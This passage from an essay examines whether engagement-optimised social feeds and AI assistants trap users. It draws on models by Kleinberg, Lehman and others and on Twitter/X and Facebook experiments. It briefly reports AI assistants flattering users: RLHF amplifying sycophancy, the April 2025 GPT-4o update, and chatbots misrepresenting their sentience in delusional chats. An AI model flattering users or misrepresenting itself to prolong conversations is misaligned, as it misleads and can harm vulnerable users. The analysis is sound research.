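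More data on what users click and watch may not show what is good for them. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views over-represent fast, emotional reactions, so software trained on them learns what people react to, which may differ from what they would choose on reflection. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, estimates how much viewing the company's recommendations generate but makes no precise claim about viewers' welfare, because the same choices could result from different mechanisms with different implications for welfare.

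### Where in the visit is the trap?

By Robertson and Hutto's criteria, the user in this model makes no mistake in opening the app, because even the version with a moreishness of 0.8 leaves the user better off by 1 than staying away would. The original feed was better still, but the company has replaced it, so the user can no longer choose it.

The mistake comes later, once the user has had enough. From then on the user could leave and gain 1 from doing something else, but takes another item that is worth nothing. Each of those steps is a small severe trap, since the user picks the worse of two available options because a cue triggers the choice. For opening the app to be a trap as well, the user would have to misjudge the visit. Suppose the moreishness is really 0.9 but the user believes that it is 0.8. The user expects to gain 1 and actually loses 4, and will go on losing until experience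 corrects the belief. (*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) extends the model to users who hold back in order to steer the algorithm, which requires them to plan ahead.)

The diagnosis depends on valuing the extra items at zero. If the four unwanted items were as good as whatever the user would otherwise have been doing, the more moreish feed would still be worth 5. A hedonist might well say that they are worth something, because people often enjoy things they can't stop doing. Sugden's objection applies here too, since the model simply assumes that the reflective self is the real one. The model shows what follows if people consume items they don't value, but not how often they do so.

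### When is engagement a good guide?

Some content is hard to put down because it is good. Kleinberg and colleagues allow for this by letting the value of items rise with their moreishness. If $v$ rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 of moreishness in the original feed, utility climbs from 5 to 6 as moreishness goes from zero to 0.5, and session length grows from 10 items to 11. Beyond 0.5, utility falls and reaches zero at a moreishness of about 0.9, while the session grows to more than 18 items. A company that maximises engagement would pass the point of highest utility without noticing, because nothing in its data changes direction there.

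Engagement can also be a poor guide to welfare when nothing is moreish. Someone who wants to fix a tap may watch a long series of videos when one short video would have been enough. In the model, this is content with a higher span and a lower value. If $v$ falls from 1.5 to 1.2 and $q$ rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the session doubles to 20 items while utility drops from 5 to 4. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best content, it either is more moreish or has a higher span and a lower value. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement serves users nearly as well as maximising their utility. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such feeds to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

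The general principle is Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It began as a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy. Despite the law's wording, optimising a stand-in for what we care about doesn't always end badly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat the measure $M$ as the sum of the true goal $G$ and an error $\xi$, and ask what happens to $G$ when we select only the cases where $M$ is very high.

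The effect of optimising a score depends on how often extreme values of the goal and the error occur. Suppose the score is the goal plus an unrelated error, both follow bell curves, and the goal has twice the variance of the error. Then about two thirds of a very high score is real benefit, and pushing the score higher keeps producing more benefit. Among the very highest scorers, the score is almost no guide to which is better, but all of them are good. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case.

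If the error has a heavy tail (enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly so) and the goal does not, the highest scores consist mostly of error. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which large errors also tend to accompany low benefit, so the expected benefit falls towards its minimum as the score rises. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a similar range, with optimisation going from useful to useless to harmful as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's.

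For a feed, the error in session length is the run of unwanted items. This run grows slowly and then sharply as moreishness rises, from one item at 0.5 to nine at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. The error could therefore have a heavy tail if a feed contains a little extremely moreish material, although users who quit would cut the tail off. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measurements of such tails in real applications. Until somebody makes them for feeds, Goodhart's law is little more than a reason for suspicion.

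### Maslow's Gridworld

*Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) models the same worry in a simulation that looks much more like an animal choosing a habitat. In Maslow's Gridworld, a simulated person moves around a board of 64 squares trying to meet the psychologist Abraham Maslow's five needs: physical needs, safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualisation (realising one's potential). The person always attends to the most basic unmet need. Each square that satisfies a need has a salience (how attractive it is), which corresponds to the cue an animal uses to choose a habitat, and a replenishment rate (how fast it satisfies the need), which corresponds to the habitat's benefit.

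In the supportive environment of Lehman's simulation, a square's attractiveness is proportional to how much it replenishes a need, so the simulated person does well by going to the most attractive square. Lehman then added squares that were highly attractive sources of belonging but satisfied that need slowly. The simulated person preferred these squares, stayed on them longer and met fewer needs overall.

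Each need has a level between 0 and 100 and drops by 1 every step. An ordinary square adds 7 per step to the need it serves, so someone with no belonging can fill up in about 17 steps. An attractive square with a quarter of the normal replenishment rate adds only 1.75, a net gain of 0.75 per step, so filling up would take 133 steps. Well before then, a more basic need such as shelter runs down to zero and the person has to go and deal with it. They then return to the same attractive square and start again, so they seldom get as far as esteem or self-actualisation.

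In a second experiment, the bad squares emerged from optimisation instead of being placed deliberately. Lehman started from the supportive environment and used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the ones that score best, to adjust the number of squares and the salience and replenishment of one kind of belonging square. When the algorithm selected for flourishing, measured by how many needs the person met, engagement rose too, because the person spent less time wandering. When it selected for engagement, both rose at first, but flourishing fell as the algorithm filled the board with attractive squares that barely satisfied anyone. In a later set of runs, people met an average of 2.38 needs in environments optimised for engagement and 3.40 in environments optimised for flourishing.

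Most of this follows from Lehman's assumptions. The simulated person remembers where squares are but never learns that some of them satisfy slowly and, unlike Kleinberg's user, can't decide to avoid the board altogether. The algorithm can raise salience and lower replenishment separately, without penalty. Under those rules, a thorough search for engagement was likely to produce squares that attract the person but satisfy slowly. Lehman calls the results intuitive given the assumptions. The simulation is evidence that the idea is coherent, but it doesn't show how people behave.

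The early period, when engagement and flourishing rise together, is more informative because it could mislead a careful company. A company that checked its users' welfare in the first months would correctly find it rising with engagement, but might then conclude that engagement would remain a safe target, not knowing that the two would later diverge.

### How better content gets passed over

Both models so far concern how long people stay, but users can also make poor choices about what to look at. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) gives each item an enrichment, its real value to the user, and a temptation, its immediate pull. The user picks the item with the highest weighted average of the two. If temptation carries three quarters of the weight, a documentary with an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2 scores 3.5, while a clip with an enrichment of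 2 and a temptation of 6 scores 5. A user who would have watched the documentary will therefore watch the clip if both are offered. Adding the clip lowers the user's enrichment by 6 points, whereas in the usual theory of recommendation an extra option can't make the user worse off, since the user is free to ignore it.

Recommending tempting content can sometimes help users, though. Anwar and colleagues also simulated users whose alternatives off the platform, such as online gambling, were on average more tempting and less enriching than the items on it. For these users, recommending whatever people click on worked better than recommending the most enriching items, which were not tempting enough to draw them away from the alternatives. Recommending by clicks did harm users whose alternatives were generally more enriching than the platform, such as a student with an exam to prepare for.

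Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, look at good content that users never get the chance to pass over. In their model, a platform shows two items at each visit, and the user picks one of them or does something else. Popular items are worth about 1 to everybody. Niche items are worth a great deal to a few people and slightly less than nothing to the rest. If one user in 100 is a fan, for instance, a niche item is worth 99 to that user and −1 to each of the other 99, so that it averages zero. (A random element is added to every choice, so people sometimes pick things they usually wouldn't.)

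Engagement measures whether users pick something, not how much they get out of it, so a fan's delight counts the same as anyone else's mild interest. When a platform offers two popular items, users pick one about 84 per cent of the time. If the platform replaces one with a niche item, users who aren't fans of it pick something only about 76 per cent of the time. Fans pick something nearly every time, but they are too few to make up the difference. Besbes and colleagues prove that when fans are rare enough, a platform that maximises engagement never shows niche items, so it never finds out who the fans are.

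They compare this with a policy that starts by showing each user one popular and one niche item, and goes back to popular items if the user shows no interest in the niche one. For a platform that values each visit 99 per cent as much as the one before it, this policy lowers engagement by 0.12 per cent and raises utility by 53.4 per cent. The loss is tiny because the platform can soon stop experimenting on users who aren't fans of the niche item. The size of the gain depends heavily on the assumption that fans benefit enormously, and the figures describe the limit in which fans become extremely rare. Besbes and colleagues also drew the value of niche items from other distributions, which the platform did not know in advance. They still found large gains in utility for small losses of engagement, but only when few enough people liked the niche items.

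This resembles the restored meadow that birds ignore because it has no tall grass, but here the ranking software makes the error. It passes over good content because it relies on a poor cue, and the user is worse off as a result. The bird could fly to the meadow but misjudges it, whereas the user would happily choose the niche item but never sees it. A user whose feed contains only popular items is therefore not strictly in an ecological trap, because the better option isn't available.

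### The three routes in feeds and assistants

A habitat can become a trap in three ways: the cue that attracts animals to it gets stronger, its quality falls, or both happen together. Each has a plausible counterpart in feeds and assistants.

Competition for clicks strengthens the cues in a feed. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can put effort into quality, which users like, or into tricks such as sensational headlines, which users dislike but which raise engagement with less effort. Users skip content that is too annoying to be worth their time, so creators who use tricks must also offer some quality. As a result, better content tends to contain more tricks, a pattern also found in Twitter data. A reader who learned to avoid every sensational headline would miss some of the best writing. In some conditions, ranking by engagement leaves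 users worse off than showing them acceptable content at random.

Page layout can also strengthen cues. In an extension of their model, Kleinberg and colleagues let users choose from several previews, any of which may trigger an impulsive choice. If each preview has a one-in-five chance of triggering one, a page with five previews has a 67 per cent chance of doing so.

In AI assistants, agreement may be the cue that training strengthens. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, companies ask people which of two answers they prefer, fit a reward model to predict these preferences, and then adjust the assistant to score highly on it. *Position* (2026), which argues that language models should serve users' long-term well-being, points out that these judgements usually cover a single session, so they favour answers that soothe and validate in the moment.

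*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that, to a first approximation, training makes an assistant more sycophantic when answers that endorse the user's belief score higher on average than answers that don't. Harder training then increases the effect. In a simple case where all endorsing answers have the same advantage, the odds of endorsement grow exponentially with the strength of the training. If training raises the share of endorsing answers from 50 to 73 per cent, training three times as hard raises it to 95 per cent. In the paper's experiments, such advantages were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every set-up tried.

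A company that trained an assistant to prolong conversations might strengthen other cues. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a message in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience, the rest was more than 50 per cent longer. These are correlations among people who had fallen into delusions, and infatuation may lead people both to express love and to keep talking. But training that selected for length would pick up the correlation whatever its cause.

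Quality can also fall while the cue stays the same. When a video site turns on autoplay, the thumbnails and videos look the same as before. The only change is that it is harder to stop watching, and a visit that used to be worthwhile may no longer be. With an assistant, the change may be in the user's life. *Position* cites a widely reported case in which a speculative late-night chat grew into an all-consuming story over several days. The assistant kept up the sense of progress and urgency while the person's sleep, eating and grip on reality deteriorated. Its replies were as rewarding on the last day as on the first, but the conversation was doing far more damage.

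In Lehman's second experiment, the algorithm made squares more attractive and less satisfying at the same time. The nearest real example is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training, along with other changes that each looked beneficial individually. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, which made it more pleasant but a worse adviser. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but users in trials had rated it well and the company launched it. OpenAI withdrew the update after users complained. It had used ratings, which seem closer to welfare than session length is, and nothing suggests that it wanted a sycophantic model. However, the complaints show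 that many users noticed the problem quickly, whereas mayflies never notice theirs.

### What the models predict

Together, the models suggest four things to look for in a feed or an assistant that has become a trap:

- When the company changes the product to raise engagement, use goes up and welfare goes down.
- Users pass over better options that are within reach, or the software never shows them.
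- The gap between engagement and welfare widens as optimisation continues.
- Some users quit abruptly after a period of heavy use.

All of the models keep people's tastes fixed, although a real system may change them, and each prediction has pitfalls.

To test whether welfare falls as use rises, researchers have to compare versions of a product, because comparing long and short sessions on the same version can give the wrong answer. In the worked example with a moreishness of 0.8, a session of 10 items leaves the user 0.3 worse off on average, and one of 50 items leaves the user 13 better off. Very long sessions mostly happen because the user stayed interested, since the span of 0.9 is higher than the moreishness. Researchers who surveyed users would find that the longest sessions were the most satisfying and might conclude that the feed was good for users, even though the changes that made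 it moreish had removed four fifths of its value to the user. If moreishness were higher than span, the pattern would eventually reverse, and the longest sessions would be the worst.

Companies can test for neglected options fairly easily. If Anwar and colleagues are right, removing one very tempting item from a list should sometimes make people more satisfied with what they watch. If Besbes and colleagues are right, showing niche items to a random sample of users should reveal a few who value them highly, with little loss of engagement. The company would have to ask users how much they value the items, because clicks alone would not show this.

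Testing whether the gap widens requires measurements over a long series of updates, because a single comparison might fall in the early period when engagement and welfare rise together. This prediction is also the easiest of the four to refute. If welfare kept rising with engagement through years of heavy optimisation, the product would be a case of benign Goodhart, and the comparison with asphalt would not apply to it.

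Abrupt quitting is harder to interpret. In Kleinberg's model, people with better things to do quit sooner. If the outside option is worth 1.2 instead of 1, the user leaves for good once moreishness passes 0.71, whereas the original user would stay until 0.83. Average session length keeps rising among those who remain, so a company will notice the problem only if it also counts the people who have stopped coming. But users in the model also quit abruptly if the feed becomes dull and the value of an item drops below $W$. Moreishness can be distinguished from dullness because it makes visits longer before the user quits.

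## Do people keep choosing feeds that leave them worse off?

Twitter was a good place to test whether a feed ranked by engagement shows people what they want, because users could choose between two versions of the feed. The ranked version started with the posts its software predicted a user would engage with, for instance by replying, reposting or lingering. The chronological version listed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first.

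For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared ranked and chronological feeds for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, and the team took the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Users read the combined set in random order and reported how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

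Milli and colleagues give the differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary. A gain of one standard deviation would lift an average score to about the 84th percentile, and a gain of 0.1 to the 54th. Tweets in the ranked feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than those in the chronological feed and made readers 0.27 angrier. They also made readers a little sadder, more anxious and happier, so the ranking seems to favour strong feeling in general. Among political tweets, the ranking mainly amplified anger. The ranked ones expressed 0.75 more of it and made readers 0.37 angrier. They also left readers with a lower opinion of the political side they opposed.

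Overall, users rated tweets in the ranked feed slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so the ranked feed was showing people political posts that held their attention but that they said they would rather not see.

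Each rating covered a single tweet, so the audit could not detect the moreishness in Kleinberg's model. Someone might want each of the first ten tweets and still regret reading the fortieth.

### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked tweets by these answers. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the twenty or so that the user had rated. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness. It was less partisan and hostile.

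Hostility fell unevenly in the simulated feed, which showed fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many attacks on the other side as before. The feed did not significantly change how readers felt about either side. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets removed most of the imbalance, even though the team had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement. A platform could choose from many more, including civil posts from political opponents that users might be glad to read.

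A feed full of agreeable attacks on a reader's political opponents may harm a country's politics without harming the reader. The ecological trap model concerns only harm to the reader, but studies of feeds often measure political harm because political scientists run many of them.

### Posts that clash with users' values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, instead judged the feed by users' values. In autumn 2024 they compared the values of 715 American users of X with the values expressed in posts, using a standard list of 19 values that includes caring, tradition and the preservation of nature. They asked which posts from followed accounts the ranked feed promoted, and whether those posts expressed what the user cared about.

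They measured the match with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones. The correlation averaged 0.30 between users' own values and the posts of the accounts they followed, so people had picked accounts that broadly suited them. It averaged −0.15 between users' values and the values the algorithm promoted. The mismatch was greater for Democrats, at −0.23, than for Republicans, at −0.04. In a replication, the Republican figure was slightly positive, while the Democratic one stayed at about −0.20.

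Replies may explain the pattern. People mostly liked and reposted what they agreed with, but Democrats' replies went, on average, to posts that clashed with their values. Although replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the engagement in the study, X weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so arguing with a post may lead X to show the user more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues have not tested whether replies have this effect, and their records of personal engagement come from 149 people.

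Users also underestimated how much the ranked feed clashed with their values. When asked what the algorithm promoted, Democrats described something close to neutral and Republicans something mildly agreeable. A trap requires the chooser to misjudge the option or fail to act on a correct judgement, and these answers are some direct evidence of misjudgement. Someone who thinks the ranked feed more or less reflects their values has less reason to look for the other tab.

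Posts that clash with a person's values may still be worth reading. In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) restricted Twitter/X users to either the ranked or the chronological timeline and recorded the news in each. The ranked timeline carried less news, but that news was less extreme, slightly more reliable and less in line with the reader's own politics. Wang and colleagues count that last difference as a mark of quality, though it would count against the feed by Epstein's standard. The change of timeline significantly altered people's behaviour on the site but had little effect on what they thought of it.

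### Do people do better on a different feed?

The second criterion requires a measure of how people fare under each option, beyond the quality of individual posts. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing one. In the summer of 2023, the team paid American users of X to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished the study. The researchers also knew which feed each person had used beforehand. 76 per cent had used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24 per cent the chronological one. This makes it possible to look at previous users of each feed separately, as the third criterion requires.

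Users who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked feed became more engaged, by 0.14 standard deviations. Those who moved the other way became less engaged, by 0.06, which could be chance. Neither move had a significant effect on well-being. Among people who gave up the ranked feed, estimated well-being was 0.01 standard deviations lower, and the margin of error allows for an improvement of only about 0.03. Among people who moved onto the ranked feed, estimated well-being was 0.03 lower, but this group was smaller and the true effect could easily be zero.

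This is the best evidence available that the ranked feed on X was not a trap compared with the chronological one, but it has some weaknesses. About 15 per cent of participants did not report keeping to their feed most of the time. The measure was based on life satisfaction, which also depends on health, money and family, so a setting in one app might make evenings more irritating without changing it.

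The chronological feed was also not a clean alternative, because using the ranked feed changed what people saw on it. By contrast, a mayfly that leaves the road finds the creek unchanged. People who moved onto the ranked feed began to follow more conservative political activists, and would have kept seeing those accounts after moving back. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout. Most participants had used the ranked feed for a long time before the study began, so the algorithm had already partly shaped their chronological feeds.

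The same problem affects earlier experiments in which academics and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave users a chronological feed during the 2020 American election. Users engaged less, and their political attitudes did not detectably change.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankings written by researchers on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 election. A browser extension reordered, replaced or added posts in each person's feed. One ranking promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning. Another also pushed insults and outrage down. The other three brought in news from credible outlets, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or posts that defied political stereotypes.

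When pooled, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. They had no detectable effect on well-being, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of that decline came from the rankings that added news and stereotype-defying posts. Stray and colleagues suspect that these rankings pushed out political posts that people valued, or that unwelcome news and surprising opinions are less pleasant to read. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced hostility without significantly worsening people's experience.

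A feed that is better for public life can be a little worse for its user. Daily use changed very little, falling by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit and rising by 19 seconds on X. The increase on X suggests that the platform's own ranking was not maximising the time people spent there, but it doesn't show that they enjoyed the time more. Stray and colleagues could alter feeds only on desktop computers, while most people scroll on their phones, so a platform that made the same changes to its feeds might see larger effects of every kind.

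Hostile posts do not seem essential to engagement. In an experiment reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes lower in people's X feeds. Stray and colleagues report that feelings towards the other party warmed by about 2.1 points after ten days. Milli and colleagues report that people kept liking and sharing posts as much as before.

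### Does leaving help?

If one version of a feed is about as good for people as another, the better habitat might be no feed at all. Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues tested this in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) by paying people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who deactivated scored about 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being. They also knew less about the news, and many used Facebook less for weeks after the payments ended.

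That study analysed roughly 1,600 people. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up about twenty times larger. Meta placed invitations at the top of users' feeds before the 2020 election, and the researchers enrolled adults who used the platform for at least 15 minutes a day and would give it up for $25 a week. A random 27 per cent received $150 to stay away for six weeks, and the rest received $25 to stay away for only the first week. Because everyone was asked to take a week off, both groups knew the study was about quitting, which made the six-week group less likely to report feeling better just because they thought they should.

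At the end, participants said how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks. The effects below are in standard deviations and compare staying away completely with the control group's ordinary use.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Fall in daily use of the app | 37 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Fall in daily use of all phone apps | 9 minutes | None detectable |
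| Overall emotional state | 0.060 better | 0.041 better |
| Happiness | 0.064 higher | 0.044 higher |
| Depression | 0.039 lower | 0.026 lower |
| Anxiety | 0.028 lower | 0.024 lower |

These are small improvements. Leaving Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to the 52.4th, and leaving Instagram to the 51.6th. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the change is equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average. The Facebook result is statistically solid. The Instagram result is less certain, because it missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance once they corrected for the chance of a fluke among the 61 outcomes they examined.

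The table also shows that people who left Instagram spent all the freed time on other apps, including TikTok, YouTube and Twitter, while those who left Facebook spent about three quarters of it on other apps. So the Instagram experiment in effect compared Instagram with other apps. We can learn little from it about whether Instagram is worse than an evening with friends, and people who spent the freed time that way might benefit more from leaving.

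### What an average can hide

An average improvement of 0.06 could mean that everyone feels slightly better, or that half of the people gain 0.3 while the other half lose 0.18. No experiment of this kind can directly distinguish these possibilities, because each person either leaves or stays, and nobody can observe how that person would have felt during the same weeks had they done the other.

Comparing groups gives researchers a partial answer. Leaving Facebook benefited people over 35 more than younger adults. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, enough to move a typical member of the group to about the 54th percentile. The estimates for young men and for older users of both sexes were less than half as large, and the true effects might be zero. This fits the widespread fear that Instagram is worst for young women, who see many flattering pictures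 of their peers there.

However, Allcott and colleagues did not plan these comparisons in advance, and the difference between the four Instagram groups falls just short of the usual standard for significance. Such findings often fail to replicate. The 2020 study had found that leaving Facebook helped already unhappy people most, but the much larger experiment found no significant difference between happier and unhappier people. It also found no significant difference between heavier and lighter users. If time on the app caused the harm, heavy users should have gained more from stopping.

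The participants were also unusual. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment. Anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave Facebook was ineligible, which excluded both the people who get the most out of it and those who find it hardest to put down. The researchers weighted their results to resemble ordinary users in race, political party, education and how they used the platform, but they could not weight for traits they had not measured, such as how hard someone would find giving up the app.

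### Why smaller trials find larger benefits

In seven earlier experiments on giving up social media for a week or longer, the estimated benefits ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 standard deviations. The average, weighted towards the more precise studies, was 0.11, nearly twice the new Facebook figure. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten randomised trials that asked people to cut down or stop, and found an even larger effect of 0.25.

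Some of the difference may be real. May's trials measured symptoms of depression, and their 1,491 participants were 24 years old on average and three quarters were women, much like the group that gained most from leaving Instagram. But even that group gained less than half as much as the participants in May's trials. In a small trial, people who have agreed to cut down usually know what the researchers hope to find, and the people they are compared with have often done nothing. May and colleagues also had to leave out six studies that did not report enough data.

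Uncontrolled results in this literature can look impressive. *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues, 2025) followed 373 young adults and reports that after a week's detox, symptoms of depression fell by 24.8 per cent, anxiety by 16.1 per cent and insomnia by 14.5 per cent. This was a cohort study with no randomised control group, and some of the participants would probably have felt better a week later anyway. Their total screen time rose slightly during the detox, so the improvement did not come from using their phones less.

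May and colleagues found that trials that asked people to cut back on social media had about twice the effect of trials that asked them to stop, and only the trials of cutting back had a significant effect when analysed alone. The difference could still be chance, but it is what we would expect if the first part of a visit is worth having and the rest is not, as in Kleinberg's model.

### The argument about teenagers

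The public worries most about adolescents, for whom the experimental evidence is weakest. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the decline in teenagers' mental health since the early 2010s, especially among girls. The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in *Nature* the same year that hundreds of studies had mostly found small, mixed or no associations. When studies did find a link, she wrote, it often seemed to be because young people who were already struggling used social media more, or differently.

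The two sides agree more about the size of the correlations than the tone of the debate suggests. May and colleagues cite several meta-analyses that put the correlation between social media use and depression at 0.11 to 0.17, so differences in use account for between 1 and 3 per cent of the differences in depression. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019) and found that digital technology use as a whole accounts for at most 0.4 per cent of the differences in well-being. Another analysis that May and colleagues cite has a more alarming result, that each extra hour a day on social media goes with a 13 per cent increase in an adolescent's likelihood of depressive symptoms. These findings can all be true, because a weak correlation across millions of teenagers can still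 involve many additional unhappy ones.

Neither statement establishes causation, and the deactivation experiment suggests that such figures are weak evidence for it. Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data, first comparing heavier with lighter users and then following the same people over time. The results differed from the experimental estimate in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. This should be equally worrying for people who cite correlations as proof of harm and people who cite weak correlations as proof of safety.

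Better evidence comes from Facebook's launch at different American colleges at different times in 2004 and 2005. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students' mental health before and after Facebook arrived and found a decline of 0.085 standard deviations. Facebook had no news feed then, so engagement ranking cannot have caused this harm. Comparison with other people's lives is a more likely explanation, and a chronological feed would not remove that.

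Averages may also be more misleading for adolescents than for adults, because a year or two makes so much difference at that age. In *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (2022), Orben and colleagues followed about 17,000 British people aged 10 to 21. Heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for girls aged 11 to 13, boys aged 14 to 15, and both sexes at 19. The link was not clear at the ages between. These are also correlations, although the heavier use came before the lower satisfaction.

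Young people in experiments don't always do what the researchers ask. In *Social media reduction and friendship outcomes in youth*, only some of the participants who were supposed to cut down did so. The researchers compared those who had reduced their use with those who hadn't, and they acknowledge that this turns the experiment into an observational study. The people who manage to cut down may differ from the rest in ways that affect the results, such as self-control or having friends to see.

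Both of the large deactivation experiments enrolled only adults. Their closest result to adolescents is for women aged 18 to 24, which is weak evidence about 13-year-old girls. Haidt would add that a teenager who quits alone while her friends stay is in a different position from one whose whole class quits together, and that experiments on individuals can't measure this difference.

### Addiction, habit and enjoyment

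Many people say they are addicted to their feeds, but most of them are probably wrong. Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) summarises research by the psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood, who surveyed 1,204 American adults in two studies. Net Influencer's *Most Instagram Users Overestimate Their Addiction to Social Media, Study Finds* reports that 18 per cent of active Instagram users said they were addicted, but only 2 per cent had enough symptoms to be at risk of addiction on a standard scale. These symptoms include urges to use the app and failed attempts to cut down. Anderson and Wood conclude that most excessive use is habit.

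May and colleagues cite a higher estimate, that 17 per cent of all users have a problematic relationship with social media. The gap between that and the 2 per cent figure probably has more to do with where researchers set the threshold than with Instagram. But a trap doesn't require addiction. Asphalt is an ecological trap for mayflies even though they aren't addicted to it.

Habit is a bigger problem for the trap theory than it first seems. People who open Instagram out of habit while waiting for the kettle keep using it, and it may do them some harm, but they have not preferred it to anything, so the first criterion is not met. Experiments in which people set limits on their own use suggest that for many of them the problem is self-control.

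People also get real benefits from feeds. *Negative psychological and physiological effects of social networking site use* reviewed 44 studies of Facebook and life satisfaction. Posting and keeping up with a large circle of friends tended to go with higher satisfaction, while passively following other people tended to go with lower satisfaction. Nearly all of these studies were surveys, and popular people have more Facebook friends to begin with, which may explain some of the link between friends and satisfaction. Still, a person who uses Facebook to stay in touch with a sister abroad gets a benefit that three questions about mood are unlikely to measure.

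### Which comparisons meet the criteria?

For adults on X, the ranked feed is not a trap when the alternative is the chronological one. Users like its posts slightly better overall, and moving to the chronological feed did not improve their well-being. This resembles the case of thick-billed longspurs in Montana's crop fields, where the hazards were obvious but the birds bred as well as they did on the prairie. A finer measure, such as mood during use or regret the next day, might still reveal harm. Showing users political posts they would rather not see is a fault in the feed, but the software picked those posts; users did not choose them over better ones.

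The comparison between using Facebook and not using it comes closer to a trap. Staying away left adults in the experiment feeling better, which satisfies the second criterion if mood is the measure. The control group offers some evidence about preference. They had spent a week without Facebook, so they knew something about what it was like, and when their accounts came back, about 90 per cent of them used it on any given day, the same as before. If we take that as a preference, they preferred the option that, on average, made people like them feel worse. This has the form of a severe trap, but the harm is small, at a couple of percentiles of mood, compared with the mayfly's loss of all its eggs.

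But the accounts came back automatically, and returning to an app is weak evidence of preference. The people who went back may also have been those who benefited from using Facebook. To call it an equal-preference trap instead, researchers would have to show that people were indifferent between having it and not having it, which the experiment did not test either. Even the loss in welfare is uncertain on an objective-list theory that counts knowledge as a good, since the 2020 study found that people who left Facebook knew less about the news.

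Young women on Instagram are the most plausible victims of a severe trap, because the estimated harm is largest for them and they can easily use other apps. No planned experiment has both confirmed the harm and recorded which of them would choose Instagram when offered the alternatives. Suspicion of a trap is stronger for girls under 18, but there is less evidence about them, and neither the trap nor its absence has been established.

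Quitting may also be the wrong alternative to test. If cutting down turns out to help more than quitting, people's mistake is closing the app too late, and an experiment that offers only Facebook or no Facebook won't detect it.

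## Do people prefer AI assistants that harm them?

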